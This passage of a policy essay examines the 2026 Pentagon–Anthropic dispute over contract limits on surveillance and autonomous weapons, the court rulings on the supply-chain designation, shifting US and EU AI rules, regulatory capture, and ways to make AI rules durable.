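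The department said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might simply have defined "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. But Anthropic complained that the department's compromise wording would have let it ignore the safeguards at will.

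Trump announced his ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology a little over an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company, including non-military business. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply-chain designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

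### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so the department can't loosen the limit by changing its policy.

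On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, which was the example Amodei had given. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that American governments have stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. But OpenAI's limits may be stronger than Anthropic's were in one respect. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters the company controls, so it has some chance of noticing a breach.

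OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations. But Hegseth needed only one other supplier to sign, and he had told Amodei that the others had never raised such concerns.

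### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In March, Lin (2026), the federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the second designation. By May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic could keep its contracts with other agencies but couldn't enter new defence contracts. The final rulings had the same outcomes.

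| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
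| Result | Struck down this designation, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and later discussed working with it on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

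If power over the model makes a supplier risky, OpenAI seems riskier than Anthropic, because its safety filters run while the Pentagon is using the model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not "honest and upfront" limits on use. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

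Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands in the meantime. Anthropic's main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

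### When the government wants the line crossed

One good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Dario Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that a tool will work. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll. Neither court would have prevented the Pentagon from switching suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

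The difference matters because taking away unrelated business punishes a company for its principles, beyond the ordinary consequence of losing one contract. In the game between A and B, a legal penalty above 3 kept both companies from crossing the line. If the government also takes 2 from any company that holds the line, crossing becomes worth 5 more than holding before the legal penalty, so that penalty must exceed 5. The government that punishes companies for holding the line would also have to impose this larger penalty for crossing it.

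A legal floor could still have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon's wording, "any lawful use," depends on what the law allows. If Congress had required a warrant before agencies could buy Americans' location records, a contract with that wording would have excluded warrantless purchases without any company having to insist on it. Unlike a company's promise, the law would have bound both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hegseth couldn't have found a more obliging supplier.

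But the executive branch would then have to police itself, often in secret. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes Trump's memorandum of 6 June, which bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of citizens. The ban adds little to existing law and leaves officials to decide what they have authorised. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. A statute on surveillance would need an enforcer outside the executive, such as a court that can inspect classified records.

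### Washington's changes of course

Federal policy on commercial AI has been no steadier. Klare notes that the administration's July 2025 plan described a race for "global dominance" and called for dismantling rules that slowed American companies. Only the states were then passing binding AI safety laws, so the administration and its allies in Congress turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

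In December Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the aim as protecting innovation from costly and inconsistent state rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. Parekh observes that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating.

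Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 gradually changed the administration's mind about federal oversight. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing new models, but he cancelled because he feared it would endanger the American lead over China. Newsday reported that he signed a version of the order on 2 June. It let developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to rebuild what it had dismantled in its first year.

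On 12 June, ten days after that order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Anthropic's Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August, officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing.

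The think tank, a persistent critic of Trump, admits that the controls on Mythos may have been justified. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay if Anthropic had never been punished. Even so, the episode shows that the government can stop a release quickly when it wants to, which many sceptics of regulation and of self-regulation had doubted. But the government had no rule to apply. Nobody outside it knew which standard a model had to meet, and the controls of 12 June applied to one company. A later president could drop the arrangement without telling anyone.

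When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warned that it gave the director of the National Security Agency enough discretion to "weaponize" reviews against companies such as Anthropic. A different agency ended up acting, under different powers. His general worry still applies to both, because a company can't easily prove that officials treated it unfairly if there is no published standard.

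On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord, an objection in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote only if no senator objects. The bill's supporters could still seek an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time, and most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and take control in January. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Every bill now before Congress lapses when it ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Any bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump promised in September that the government would not limit AI's development. He has changed his position before,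 most recently within ten days in June. Still, new state laws seem more likely in 2027 than a federal minimum.

### Europe's delay and its new ban

The EU has also changed its rules, even though they are set by statute. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

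Companies were supposed to show compliance by following European technical standards, and the delay came partly because the bodies that write those standards hadn't finished. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also pressed for a two-year pause. They got only part of what they asked for, but the delay still favoured companies that had put off preparing over those that had already paid to comply. A company facing the new deadline might reasonably wait to see whether it moves again.

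The same amendment added the ban on nudification apps. Legislators found it easy to be strict there because hardly anybody will defend an app for undressing strangers in photographs, whereas the high-risk duties would have imposed costs on thousands of respectable businesses. This gives some hope that governments would keep a short list of widely accepted limits, but a duty to finish the network test before release would fall on some of the richest companies in the world.

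Even there, the EU has so far kept the part of the Act that matters most to competition between frontier developers. The amendment didn't postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers took effect on schedule, though the Commission has yet to impose a fine under these rules.

### Whether large developers write the rules for themselves

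Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few large companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they pay lobbyists and experts. The public has more to lose in total, but each person has too little at stake to study the subject. Regulators also depend on the industry for information, and many hope to work in it later.

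Strict rules can suit a large company because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they take 0.03 percent of a developer's $30 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's $20 million. The large company can gain even from a rule it dislikes if the rule drives smaller competitors out of business. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) makes this case against Amodei. It argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests he wants, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff the compliance work. It adds that limits on open models would push small businesses into buying access from companies like Anthropic.

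After the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent. Although the regulation applied to companies of every size, websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and the market became about 17 percent more concentrated.

A size threshold spares small developers most of this burden. The ten-person start-up earns too little to face SB 53's heaviest duties, and the law Amodei proposes would exempt it too. But a revenue threshold can also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on the model is safer. No threshold helps a start-up that builds its product on someone else's open-weight model if the law blocks the release of that model's next version. That part of the objection is still valid, and legislators have to weigh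 it against the danger of a release that nobody can withdraw.

Large AI developers have mostly lobbied against strict rules, which suggests that such rules don't reliably protect them. Time magazine reported that in 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

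Anthropic is the main exception. It endorsed SB 53, opposed the 2025 attempt to preempt state laws, and gave $20 million to a political group on the other side. These actions could reflect either a wish to burden its rivals or sincere support for regulation. The limits it proposes on training would bind Anthropic too, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. Its support for limits on open models is harder to judge, because they would restrict competitors but not its own products.

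On this record, large developers are more likely to capture the law by weakening it than by making it too strict. The reduced fines in California and New York also support this. A rule that costs a large developer almost nothing but still requires a small one to hire a lawyer would have the faults of both. Legislators can guard against this by setting both high thresholds and serious penalties.

### Making a rule hard to undo

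No legislature can bind its successors completely, but it can raise the number of people who would have to agree before a rule disappeared.

| Protection | What a government must do to escape it |
|---|---|
| Executive order | Sign another order |
| Ordinary statute | Repeal it, or stop enforcing it |
| Independent agency | Replace its leaders or stop its work |
| Private right to sue | Change the statute, or persuade courts to narrow it |
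| Federal minimum with stricter state laws | Persuade Congress to preempt the states |
| Treaty | Give notice and withdraw |
| Right without an emergency exception | Break it openly, or redefine it |

An independent agency is meant to keep enforcing a law even when the president would rather it didn't. This protection has weakened in the United States. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Secure funding doesn't guarantee enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't withhold it, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told staff to stop most of their work. An AI regulator funded by fees from developers could also end up with a head who didn't want to enforce the law.

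Private lawsuits don't depend on an official deciding to sue. Illinois and Texas both have laws against collecting people's fingerprints or face scans without consent. Illinois has let individuals sue since 2008, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and none did until 2022. That case, against Meta, settled for $1.4 billion. A determined official can therefore win more than private plaintiffs do, but the law may go unused until one decides to act.

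Private rights to sue also bring weak claims, and companies then lobby against those rights. Illinois reduced the damages under its biometric privacy law in 2024, after its supreme court had ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. With AI, a skipped safety test may also have no victim until it is too late to prevent the harm. A legislature could let employees or qualified nonprofits sue for an order to complete the test. They would receive no payment, so they would have little reason to bring a weak claim. Even under a friendly administration, a company would still have to persuade a judge not to order the test.

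A federal minimum that allows stricter state laws lets states protect the public when the federal government loses interest. Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, but 30 states now require more. Similarly, after Trump revoked the federal AI requirements in 2025, California and New York passed their own. The administration would prefer a single national standard, and 50 different versions of the network test would indeed waste a lot of engineers' time. But only about five frontier developers would have to comply, and each could meet the strictest version everywhere, so the waste is tolerable. States can do little to constrain the Pentagon, though, because they can't regulate how the federal government fights wars.

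If the rule is part of a treaty, foreign governments would also object to its repeal. But treaties usually let members leave, as the United States left a missile treaty on six months' notice. A notice period would still have some value for AI, since it would warn other governments before a race resumed. Many agreements also exclude the uses that governments care about most. For example, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't require members to apply it to activities that protect national security.

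Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government can suspend many rights in a war or public emergency, including the right to privacy, but a few, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exception. A rule without exceptions would have answered the Pentagon's strongest argument, that military necessity overrides a supplier's ethical objections. Such a rule would be better suited to banning help with weapons that could kill millions than to banning surveillance, because most people think some surveillance is justified in an emergency. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons.

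Governments have evaded absolute bans by redefining what is banned and by breaking the ban in secret. In 2002, when American law and an international convention already banned torture, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The ban remained, but under that definition it no longer covered what interrogators wanted to do. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories.
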